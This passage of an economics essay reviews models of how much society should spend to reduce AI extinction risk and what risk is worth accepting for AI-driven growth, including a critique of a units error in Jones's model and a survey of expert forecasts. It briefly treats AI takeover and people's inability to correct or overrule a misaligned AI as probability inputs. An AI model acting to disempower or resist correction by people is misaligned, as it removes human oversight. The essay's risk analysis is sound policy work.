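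Jones starts with a person whose VSL is $10 million, who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death if willingness to pay is proportional to the risk. This is more than a year's GDP per head, or about 5 percent of GDP a year when spread over 20 years. That amount would be right only if it removed the entire risk, so Jones built a model that accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk.

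In the model, an average person divides an income y between consumption c and spending on mitigation x. At the end of a period, usually ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption now, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and β discounts the future. Nobody in the baseline model cares about later generations. At the best level of spending,

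u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V

Economists call this the first-order condition. The left side is the utility lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the discounted value of the life at stake. As long as the right side is bigger, the person gains by spending more.

Jones rewrites the condition in terms of s, the share of income that goes on mitigation:

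s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent. The remaining risk is δ, and v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates v by dividing $10 million by the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000, which gives about 180. He then takes 1 percent for the risk and 0.01 for the elasticity:

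0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Spending about 1.8 percent of GDP to reduce AI catastrophe risk could be worthwhile. Of the inputs to this calculation, only the 180 comes from data. Jones calls an elasticity of at least 0.01 plausible but doesn't estimate it, and an elasticity ten times smaller would lower the result to about 0.18 percent of GDP.

For a full solution, he needs a formula for how the risk responds to spending:

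δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ0 + φ·δ0·e^(−a·x)

With no spending, the risk is δ0. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and the parameter *a* measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets *a* by asking what share of the removable risk spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. The table lists his main inputs and the ranges he uses in simulations.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
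|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending (δ0) | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50 percent | 0 to 100 percent |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | 50 percent | 0 to 99 percent |
| Value of life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones lowers the $10 million to $7.5 million because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left after a decade. Discounted at about 1 percent a year, that amount equals roughly 120 years of consumption. He also assumes a relative risk aversion of 2, as Hall and colleagues did.

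### Results and sensitivity

At the baseline, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Each row below changes one input from the baseline.

| Case | Spending, percent of GDP a year | Remaining risk, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 | 1.20 |
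| Spending can remove only 20 percent of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

These figures come from a March 2025 working paper. They seem to still appear in the published version, since the volume's editors, Agrawal and colleagues, give a baseline of around 16 percent, and in the abstract of his chapter, Jones still recommends at least 1 percent in most scenarios.

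The baseline share of 16 percent is almost nine times the rough estimate of 1.8 percent, mainly because the elasticity is much larger. The elasticity is 0.275 at the best level of spending, compared with 0.01 in the rough estimate. The other two factors are smaller than in the rough estimate, with a remaining risk of 0.67 percent and a life worth about 103 years of consumption. The three factors multiply to about 0.19, which gives the 16 percent share.

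The best share of GDP to spend rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. It is 7.2 percent if spending a full year's GDP would eliminate 20 percent of the removable risk, 15.8 percent if it would eliminate 50 percent, and 12.5 percent if it would eliminate 80 percent. The share falls at the end because less spending is needed to remove most of the risk.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent. When he let the risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of simulations in which the best level was zero fell to 12.8 percent.

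One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In Gilson's (2026) article about the model for Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not give an exact figure, but that the right amount is far above current spending. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, tested a range of AI scenarios for the whole world and also found that people should devote a significant part of their income to preventing extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that society treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths, but calls the case for significant investment seemingly "incontrovertible".

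### When the best amount is nothing

In Jones's model, mitigation isn't worth starting if even the first dollar buys too little safety. He shows that this happens, approximately, when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, WTP is half of 1 percent of 120 years, or 0.6. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold.

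The product falls below 1 if any of three inputs is small enough: the risk, the share of it that spending can remove, or the effectiveness of spending. Dividing the removable share or the effectiveness by five gives 0.6, and a risk of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent gives 0.3. Gilson explains the simulations that end at zero as cases where the risk is negligible or the efforts would be ineffective, but a combination of moderately pessimistic inputs has the same effect. Suppose the risk is 0.5 percent, spending can remove a quarter of it, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of that removable part. Each input is half its baseline value, and the product is less than 0.4. The simulations draw all three inputs from ranges that start at zero, so it isn't surprising that a third of them end at zero.

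### A problem with the units

The baseline result is inconsistent with its own inputs. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 0.4 years' GDP.

A simpler check uses the baseline in Jones's August 2025 slides, in which spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per expected death, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, while a year's GDP is about $86,000 per person.

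The model appears to mix decades with years. It counts income and spending over the ten-year period but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 decades of it, so the model values safety, relative to its cost, at ten times what a VSL of $10 million implies. The same error would explain why T appears in the condition for zero spending. Without the error, the baseline product would be 0.3 instead of 3, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

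The correction is easy to apply because the best level of spending depends on the risk multiplied by the value of life, so dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's results for risks of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent therefore apply to risks of 5, 10 and 20 percent. With his other baseline inputs, spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, it is worthwhile only if spending a year's GDP would eliminate at least four-fifths of the removable risk. The simulations have the same problem, and in a corrected version the best level of spending would be zero more than a third of the time.

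Another way to reconcile the numbers is to treat the 15.8 percent as a share of a single year's GDP, or about 1.6 percent a year for ten years. But each dollar would then have to be ten times as effective as Jones assumes.

Large spending can still be justified for someone who thinks the risk is high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If that were the risk over the next decade, optimal spending in the corrected model would still be 8.3 or 15.8 percent of GDP a year. It would be zero under the tournament experts' forecast of 1.1 percent by 2050, and the superforecasters' forecast is far lower.

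A small programme could also be worth funding where the model's optimal spending is zero, because the assumed curve may badly understate how much the first dollars reduce the risk. On Jones's baseline curve, the first $100 billion lowers the risk by only about 1 in 90,000, short of the 1 in 34,000 needed to break even. But he chose that curve by guessing the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion, and that guess is weak evidence about the effect of the first $100 billion. If early AI safety research is three times as productive as the curve implies, the $100 billion is worth spending even at a risk of 1 percent.

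## Weighing faster growth from AI against extinction

Models of safety spending, such as Jones's, assume that someone will build advanced AI. Other models address whether building it is worth the danger, by calculating what chance of extinction people should accept for AI that would otherwise make everyone much richer. The answer depends on the VSL, which determines how much life is worth relative to consumption. The more a year of life is worth compared with a year's spending, the smaller the risk people should take for extra wealth.

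### Ten percent growth against a yearly risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became the journal article *The AI Dilemma* (2024), imagines a society that can switch on a powerful AI and choose how long to run it. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Jones sets g at 10 percent and tries risks of 1 and 2 percent, which he calls "completely made up". Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

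δ × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v at about 6 today, as Hall and colleagues did for COVID-19, but bases it on a VSL of $10 million, 40 remaining years of life and average consumption of $40,000. At a risk of 1 percent, a year of use costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption and brings a gain of 10 percent, so society should switch the AI on. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and society should switch the AI off when v reaches 10.

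How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. At 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

| Relative risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
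|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At a risk of 2 percent a year, the cost is 12 percent of consumption, and society should never switch the AI on in any of the three cases.

These thresholds are sensitive to ordinary choices in calculating the value of a year of life. In his later spending model, Jones puts average consumption at $56,000, which lowers v to about 4.5. With logarithmic utility, society should then run even the 2 percent AI for about five years. But if an analyst discounts the 40 years at 3 percent, a year of life is worth about $433,000, or nearly 11 times the original consumption figure of $40,000, and society should reject even the 1 percent AI.

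The model also assumes no growth without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024), a blog post that extends the paper, allows for 2 percent growth when the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15.

### How a ceiling on utility limits the risk

When relative risk aversion is above 1, utility has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. Take a risk aversion of 2, and set today's consumption at 1 and today's utility at 6. Utility is then 7 − 1/c, which approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. Suppose AI offers infinite consumption with probability 1 − p and death with probability p, and the alternative is to stay at today's level forever. The gamble breaks even when

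(1 − p) × 7 = 6

so p is 1/7, or about 14 percent. Nobody should accept a larger risk, however rich the survivors would be. The table repeats the calculation for smaller gains and other levels of risk aversion.

| Consumption multiplied by | Tolerable risk, risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% | 7.7% |
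| Infinity | Anything below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough gain in consumption justifies almost any risk. Jones finds this unappealing and, like many economists, prefers values of risk aversion above 1. A higher VSL also lowers the tolerable risk. If a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption instead of six, the highest tolerable risk at a risk aversion of 2 would fall from 1 in 7 to 1 in 13.

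### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones assumes that society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and that adoption carries a single risk of extinction at the start. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
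|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2, the limit for infinite consumption is half the 14.3 percent in the simpler example, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver half of the discounted gain anyway.

Halving the death rate has a much larger effect than infinite wealth. In the model, the death rate falls from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Both change how many years people can expect to live, whereas extra consumption adds less and less to a life. At his discount rate, halving mortality raises the expected total from 50 discounted years of life per person to about 67. A 25 percent risk of extinction would bring that total back to 50, so people would break even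 at that risk even if AI made no one richer.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the limit on acceptable extinction risk. With very little discounting, infinite consumption alone justifies a risk of only 3.1 percent at a risk aversion of 2, because extinction would destroy a longer future. If AI also halves mortality, the limit rises to 91 percent. That figure depends on a discount rate at which the discounted years rise from about 180 to 2,000, and it is too sensitive to the choice of rate to guide a decision.

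The offset is real, but Jones probably makes it too large by holding mortality without AI at 1 percent forever. Progress that medicine would make without AI should not count as a benefit of AI. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner also question whether a percentage point of extinction risk is exactly equivalent to a percentage point of ordinary mortality risk. For people who care about their children, knowing the children will survive is a partial consolation for their own death, and extinction removes it. They may therefore require a gain of more than one percentage point in ordinary survival to accept one percentage point of extinction risk.

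### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner divide the danger into four steps. Transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, people may still be unable to correct the AI when its goals later turn out to be wrong, with probability p₄. The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

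p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each step has a probability of 50 percent, the total probability is 19 percent. They argue that explosive growth also requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The choice is therefore between safe growth of 1.75 percent a year and much faster growth under an AI that nobody can overrule.

In the baseline case, AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, the discount rate is 3 percent and relative risk aversion is 1.5. A planner acting for everyone would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If a takeover were certain to lead to extinction eventually, the planner would accept it only if people had at least 196 years before extinction. If the danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never accept it.

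The 0.28 percent limit is far stricter than Jones's, and most of the difference comes from how the models value life. In Growiec and Prettner's model, life has zero utility at subsistence, and their results imply that the average person now consumes about 47,000 times that level. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, subsistence would be $1 a year. People in the model already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing.

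The next table shows the value of a year of life that this implies, and the limit using Jones's value of six years of consumption. The last two columns are new calculations from the published results.

| Relative risk aversion | Tolerable risk in their model | Implied value of a life year, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk if a life year is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
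| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

No wage study or survey supports a value of 430 years of consumption, which is about 70 times what a VSL of $10 million implies. With an ordinary VSL, the tolerable risk still falls steeply as risk aversion rises, but it stays well above a fraction of a percent.

Growiec and Prettner's other main finding depends less on this. They ask how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the danger completely, using logarithmic utility as a cautious case. For a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years, the planner would give up at least 10 percent every year, forever. At their baseline growth and discount rates, the figure is 25 percent. Using Jones's value of life would lower that to about 20 percent, and the lowest figure in their range from 12 percent to about 7 percent.

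They conclude that even the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent justifies such a payment. But the calculation assumes that the takeover has already happened, at which point the risk is about 2 percent. In their illustration of LeCun's view, the risk is 0.01 percent only because a takeover has a 1 in 200 chance of happening. Most of the payment would also come from people far richer than people are today. After ten years of 30 percent growth, they would consume 20 times as much as now, and could give up a quarter of that and still have 15 times as much. The finding is a good reason to take small risks seriously, but it doesn't show that today's governments should spend a tenth of national consumption on AI safety.

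### Whether to wait

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until research has made it safer, but he doesn't model this. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does, and he counts only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once increases expected lifespan if

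(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk of death x below 97 percent. The VSL drops out because the calculation compares years with years. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Discounting matters too, since applying a 3 percent rate to Bostrom's original assumptions lowers the limit from 97 to about 44 percent.

Breaking even with never having AI is a weak test for launching it if people can wait. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any one year. If the risk from launching is 20 percent and a year of research would cut it to 18 percent, waiting raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80 to 82 percent. That is a relative gain of 2.5 percent, which the chance of dying during the year almost exactly cancels. Waiting would be justified only if research reduced the risk faster than this. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress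 just after developers have a system they can test, so in many of his cases the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

Short pauses look less beneficial in models that account for economic growth. Houlden considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare only if risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. Otherwise, the welfare lost from delayed growth exceeds the gain from added safety.

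A pause may also be impossible to sustain. The AI Futures Project, a research group, judges that an 18-month rush to AI better than top experts would carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and that a rival could catch up in about a year. Starting from these judgements, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could cap the risk at about 5 percent a month without delaying development by more than 12 months. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research must halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 of the 30 months available if all the computing power went to safety. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

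One plan that works at 69 percent of the assumed productivity is to spend the first year entirely on safety, then develop AI at the original pace while putting all spare computing power into more safety research. This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Gan doesn't convert the risk and the lost value into a common unit. In Jones's second model, with a risk aversion of 2, an 8 percent risk would be slightly too high to accept for infinite wealth alone but acceptable if AI also halved mortality. The comparison is rough because Gan's catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, which might not kill everyone.

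### Who takes the risk and who gains

All these models average over people who would want different things. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average in Jones's first model should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent. Bostrom finds a similar conflict over timing, since people who are old, sick or poor gain most from an early launch, while the young and comfortable lose less by waiting. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that the benefits go mainly to the owners of AI companies while everyone shares the danger.

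The people who decide may not resemble the average person either. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the choice, and suspect that they are unusually willing to gamble. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even higher risks. Safety research might then fail to reduce the total risk, because it could persuade selfish actors to launch AGI sooner.

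Bostrom says his calculation gives no weight to future generations. Jones includes them, but treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view could justify lower limits.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom also leaves out consent. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. His guess about public opinion is untested, and people's answers about such a strange choice might be unreliable. But workers who accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for extra pay have not agreed to a 1 in 7 chance of extinction, and a planner who infers that they would accept it is making the choice for them.

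## How far the AI estimates can be trusted

Most estimates of what AI safety is worth start from a chance of extinction of about 1 percent. That is at least 100 times the yearly risk of death in most of the jobs used to estimate the VSL. Extinction would also kill everyone at once, and forecasters disagree about its probability by a factor of more than 100. The people who create the danger never asked everyone else to accept it. Some of these differences from job risks could change the results completely, though others hardly affect them.

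### What a person could pay to remove a 1 percent risk

Jones's figure of $100,000 for avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is more than an average American's yearly income, which is about $85,000. The table applies Hammitt's formula for large risks to someone who pays to eliminate a 1 percent risk of death. The two right-hand columns use different values for the wealth elasticity of VSL.

| What the payment comes from | Means | Payment, elasticity 1 | Payment, elasticity 3 |
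|---|---|---|---|
| One year's income | $85,000 | $58,600 | $38,500 |
| Ten years' income | $850,000 | $93,900 | $84,900 |
| Lifetime wealth (20 years' income) | $1.7 million | $96,600 | $91,500 |

At an elasticity of 1, a person who can draw only on this year's income pays $58,600 and has $26,400 left to live on. With lifetime wealth of $1.7 million, they pay $96,600, almost the full $100,000. So the strength of the objection that nobody could pay at the full VSL depends on whether the money comes from one year's income or from lifetime wealth.

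An individual can borrow against future earnings, but a whole country can't easily consume what it hasn't produced yet. If the danger is ten years away, though, the country can spend ten years of output. The middle row therefore seems to fit Jones's baseline best, and its payment is only about 6 percent below the proportional figure. If the danger were three years away, the payment would be about 18 percent below. The gap also grows with the risk. Removing a 10 percent risk is worth $1 million per person in strict proportion, but about $571,000 if the money has to come from ten years' income.

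None of this counts against Jones's full model, in which each further dollar of lost consumption reduces utility more than the last. At his baseline spending of 15.8 percent of income, giving up another dollar reduces utility about 41 percent more than giving up the first. The tenfold error from confusing years with decades in that model is a much bigger problem than the size of the risk.

### Whether extinction is the sum of everyone's deaths

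To use the VSL, Jones has to assume that everyone dying is exactly as bad as all the individual deaths added together. Chevalier doubts that societies behave as if this were true. The economist Danial Lashkari raises the same doubt in the slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), and adds that some existential catastrophes might not kill people. Lashkari's examples are mass unemployment, a concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment people find in work.

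The VSL can't put a price on futures in which people are alive but no longer in charge, but some AI forecasts include them. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so some of the probability they reported belongs to such futures. An analyst who multiplies the whole probability by the VSL counts disempowered people as dead. Many people might consider disempowerment as bad as death, but wage studies contain no evidence about it.

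The usual reply to the doubt about extinction is that the sum of individual deaths is a lower bound, because it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Jones values a newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old, so counting just one future generation as large as the present one triples the loss. People alive now may also regard extinction as worse than their own death, both for their children's sake and because many of them care about the survival of a language, religion or science they inherited.

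The lower bound is convincing as a claim about how bad extinction would be, at least to anyone who thinks future lives are worth having. Chevalier notes that philosophers disagree about whether extinction would be bad at all. But her doubt is mainly about what people are willing to pay, which is what cost-benefit analysis measures. People might agree that extinction is the worst possible outcome and still pay less than the VSL implies, because they can't picture it or because they expect somebody else to deal with it.

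### What governments spend on asteroids

Chevalier tests this with asteroids, a danger that governments already spend money on. A large asteroid could kill everyone, as AI might, and a country that deflects one also protects countries that paid nothing. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or wider by 2020, but provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015 with the DART mission, which changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022.

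Her calculation runs as follows:

1. An asteroid that could cause civilisation to collapse has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of hitting the Earth each year. A smaller "city-killer" has a 1 in 20,000 chance, and the United States covers about 2 percent of the Earth's surface. Together these give a yearly risk to the country of 2.4 in a million.
2. Chevalier guesses that the American programme has permanently halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a cut of 12 in a million.
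3. For 340 million Americans, the cut prevents about 4,100 expected deaths.
4. The programme has cost at most about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per expected death.

That is a tenth of Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for a life saved a decade from now. If Americans valued protection from AI at the same rate, the benefits in his analysis would fall by 90%.

The $0.75 million figure is sensitive to its assumptions, however. The calculation treats a city-killer that lands anywhere in the United States as if it killed all 340 million people. Such an asteroid would kill only a small fraction of them, so leaving it out is more accurate. That lowers the expected deaths prevented to about 2,400 and raises the implied value to $1.2 million. The assumption that the programme halves the danger from the remaining asteroids is also doubtful. DART moved an asteroid of city-killer size, and may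 have done much less to reduce the danger from the far larger ones that threaten civilisation. If the programme removed only a tenth of that danger, the implied value would be about $6 million, close to the benchmark, though counting more than ten years of protection would lower it again.

The average cost of safety is also different from the cost of the last bit bought. Chevalier assumes constant returns, meaning that every extra dollar buys as much safety as the one before. In that case, a government that valued lives at $7.5 million would have kept spending. But if the first few billion dollars paid for the easy work and the next few would achieve little, a government could stop at an average of $0.75 million per death and still value lives at ten times that. Chevalier accepts that diminishing returns would raise the figure, but still thinks spending is probably low.

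She offers several explanations for why it might be low. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths. Or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether the government is spending enough on such an unlikely event. A 2023 Pew survey supports the second explanation, since 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA and only 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it.

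Her other explanation is free riding, in which countries let others pay for protection because they will benefit anyway. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. Free riding explains spending in the rest of the world better than spending in the United States, because the $0.75 million figure is based only on American lives. At that price, the United States would gain from spending more even if no other country contributed.

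Free riding could be a worse problem for AI than for asteroids, because developing AI brings immediate profits, whereas nobody gains from having asteroids around. Chevalier expects that other countries might leave safety research to the United States, and that if the United States restrained its own AI companies, poorer countries in particular might develop riskier systems to catch up.

Other dangers have attracted more money than asteroids. Lashkari puts current American spending on limiting climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent, apparently of GDP, which is close to the 1 percent minimum that Jones recommends for AI in most of his scenarios. Low spending on asteroids is good evidence that governments can neglect a rare catastrophe, but weak evidence that their citizens want them to.

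### The disputed probability

If a safety programme removes a fixed share of the risk, its benefit is proportional to the size of the risk. A tenfold disagreement about the probability therefore becomes a tenfold disagreement about the benefit.

AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction or disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyses 1,321 researchers' answers to the 2023 survey question about it. The median answer was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Using the mean instead of the median roughly triples the estimated benefit. An analyst who gives every researcher equal weight should use the mean, although it depends heavily on a minority with very high estimates.

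Kauk also asked 241 language models the question. Their answers were much closer together, with a median of 10 percent. This result adds little, because the models' training data probably included published polls, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

The newest expert forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts was surveyed in May and June 2026 on the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median estimate is 0.08 percent by 2030 and 1 percent by 2050. If AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median estimates are 1 percent and 5 percent. The slow scenario has become harder to believe since the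 survey, given the large collection of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the widest gap, from a smaller exercise that brought together 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

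The next table applies this to the $100 billion programme that breaks even if it lowers every American's risk of death by 1 in 34,000. The table assumes that an existential catastrophe kills everyone and that the panel's catastrophe kills exactly 10 percent, and ignores discounting.

| Forecast | Chance of the event | Chance that a given person dies | Share of that risk the programme must remove |
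|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned experts, by 2100 | 20% | 20% | 0.015% |
| AI researchers' median, no date | 5% | 5% | 0.06% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress, by 2050 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sceptics, by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 2.5% |
| Expert panel, slow progress, by 2050 | 1% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Expert panel, slow progress, by 2030 | 0.08% | 0.008% | 37% |

The required share varies by a factor of about 2,500. Different dates and definitions explain some of this, but the concerned experts and the sceptics answered the same question, and their answers still differ by a factor of 167.

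Some current and former employees of AI companies give higher numbers. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports one such estimate for the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), lists two more. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These are personal judgements made under different conditions, so averaging them would make little sense.

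Other high estimates are for much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. But a catastrophe in that study can mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An analyst who multiplied those probabilities by the value of everyone's life would exaggerate the benefit enormously.

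How researchers ask may matter as much as whom they ask. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when respondents had to give a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they had to give odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also finds that wording strongly affects the results of expert surveys. It adds that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, so nobody can check their calibration.

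Lashkari also quotes two critics of the 2023 survey. The author Nirit Weiss-Blatt complains that people already worried about existential risk funded, phrased and analysed it. Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, thinks it asks how much people should worry instead of analysing particular risks. These are fair criticisms of one survey, but they can't explain the gap between the concerned experts and the sceptics, because both groups took part in the same exercise.

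### Planning for the worst plausible probability

When nobody knows the odds, Lashkari suggests, a government might not want to settle on a single probability. In the rule on the slides, known as max-min, the planner first lists every probability that seems plausible. The planner then judges each policy by the probability that makes it look worst, and picks the policy that does best on that test:

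maximise over policies a: the lowest value, over plausible π, of π(a)·u(catastrophe) + (1 − π(a))·u(no catastrophe)

Here π(a) is the chance of catastrophe under policy a, and u is the utility of each outcome. Since catastrophe is the worse outcome, the rule makes the planner act as if the highest plausible probability of catastrophe were correct.

Suppose the $100 billion programme, which costs each American $294, would remove 1 percent of the risk. If the risk is 0.12 percent, as the sceptics estimate, the programme is worth $120 per person, which is less than it costs. If the risk is 20 percent, as the concerned experts estimate, it is worth $20,000 per person at the full VSL. A planner who follows the max-min rule would fund it. A planner who is 99.5 percent sure that the sceptics are right, and weights the two estimates by that confidence, gets an average risk of about 0.22 percent.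 The benefit is then $219 per person, so this planner would reject the programme.

The rule is attractive if being wrong about extinction is much worse than wasting some money, but it doesn't account for how plausible the worst estimate is. Its recommendation depends on which probabilities the planner includes, so people who disagree about the odds will still disagree about which estimates to include.

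Planning for the worst case can also lead to doing nothing. If the plausible cases include one where the risk is 20 percent however much anyone spends, that case is the worst for every policy, and the best response to it is to save the money. Hammitt reports a related result by the economist Nicolas Treich, that dislike of uncertain odds need not increase what people will pay for protection when they are also uncertain whether it works. Whether much AI safety research works is also uncertain, so uncertainty about the danger does not automatically justify spending more on that research.

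Lashkari's other suggestion seems more useful in practice. Jones's model includes only one decision for the whole period, but governments learn about the danger while AI develops and can change course. They could start with programmes that are worth funding even on low estimates of the risk, pay for research that would narrow the range of estimates, and spend more if the evidence points to greater danger. But some warnings may come too late to act on.

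### Risk without consent

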